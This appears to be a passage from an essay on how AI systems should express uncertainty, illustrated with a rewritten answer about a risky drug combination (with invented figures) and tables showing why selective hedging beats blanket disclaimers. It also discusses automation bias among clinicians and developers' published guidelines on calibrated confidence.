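Professional training offers some protection against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which AI explanations increased this bias among laypeople, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

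That protection has limits. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations in medical information written by GPT-4o. The clinicians found 15.8% of the hallucinations, and did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. Ashoo notes that the encounters were simulated and that experienced doctors might do better.

He also describes a randomised trial of physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who saw recommendations containing errors were 76% accurate, compared with 90% in the control group. The training didn't prevent automation bias, but the trial doesn't show whether training reduced it, because every participant had been trained.

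A clinic therefore can't assume that a doctor who signed off on an AI answer noticed its weak points, so the answer has to make them easy to find.

### One answer, rewritten

The woman's AI system said it was 95% sure that the half dose was safe. It is unclear what the other 5% refers to. It could mean that the combination harms 5% of patients, or that there is a 5% chance that the half dose is still too high for people like her. These are different risks. If the second is what it means, and too high a dose would cause a dangerous heart rhythm in 60% of such patients, her own risk from it is

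0.05 × 0.60 = 3%

Here is a version that tells her what she needs to know, with invented figures:

> I advise against starting the antifungal until your pharmacist or heart clinic has checked it. At half the usual dose, you would probably be fine, but I estimate a 3% chance of a dangerous heart rhythm during the two-week course. The true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. With your heart tablet alone, the chance would be about 0.3%. I based this on how the liver breaks down the two drugs and on one case report. I found no study of patients who took both, and I haven't seen your kidney results, your latest heart tracing or a list of your other medicines. If you have ever fainted while taking these drugs together, or your heart tracing is abnormal, I would advise against the combination.

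The claim is now about a specific harm over a specific period, so its probability has a clear meaning. The word "safe" is gone, because many people wouldn't use it for a 3% chance of a dangerous heart rhythm. The range shows that the estimate is rough, and the figure for the heart tablet alone gives her something to compare it with.

The second paragraph gives the basis for the advice and what the system did not check. Her pharmacist can look up the case report and fill in the missing test results. The last paragraph shows what would change the advice, and might prompt her to mention a fainting episode she hadn't thought relevant.

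The instruction to wait comes first because a summary may keep only one sentence. If the answer began with "you would probably be fine", a hurried receptionist might pass on only that. The explanation of liver enzymes is now only a few words, because a longer one can make her more confident in the answer without helping her judge it. A pharmacist who wants the details could ask for them.

If the system's real error rate is much higher than its estimate, a range of 1% to 10% could mislead her more than a vague warning would. Developers would also have to test the wording on patients, who may focus on "probably" and ignore the numbers.

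### Whether constant hedging teaches people to ignore it

People who see a warning on every answer may stop reading them, much as hospital staff can stop reacting to alarms that sound all day. Participants answered eight questions in Kim's study and 40 in Steyvers', so neither study shows what happens after months of use.

A warning attached to everything also carries no information. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. If it hedges all of them, a hedged answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, which is what a user would have assumed anyway. Now suppose it hedges only 100 answers, including 40 of the wrong ones:

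| | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Not hedged | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |

Someone who checked only the hedged answers would review a tenth of all answers and could catch 80% of the errors. She would have good reason to keep paying attention, because the warnings would often be justified. The objection therefore applies well to standard disclaimers, but it is much weaker against hedges that appear when the system has a specific reason for doubt.

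This approach requires a system that can tell which of its answers are doubtful, and current models do that unevenly. The approach also leaves ten errors without a warning, and users who have learned to trust unhedged answers will be less likely to catch them. Where an error could be very harmful, as with the woman's drugs, the system should say what it hasn't checked, even if it is confident.

AI developers take a similar view in their published guidelines. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. Needless hedging is therefore a fault, but a smaller one than false confidence. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that models should express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does.

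Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks them to acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than they have. It also warns against needless caveats.

Such guidelines describe what developers want, but testers keep finding overconfidence, which shows that models don't reliably follow them. Developers could test readers as well as models by showing people a system's answers, asking how likely each one is to be right, and comparing those estimates with the results. If people rated a group of answers 90% likely to be right and only 60% were, the uncertainty would not have reached them, even if the model's own figure had been correct.
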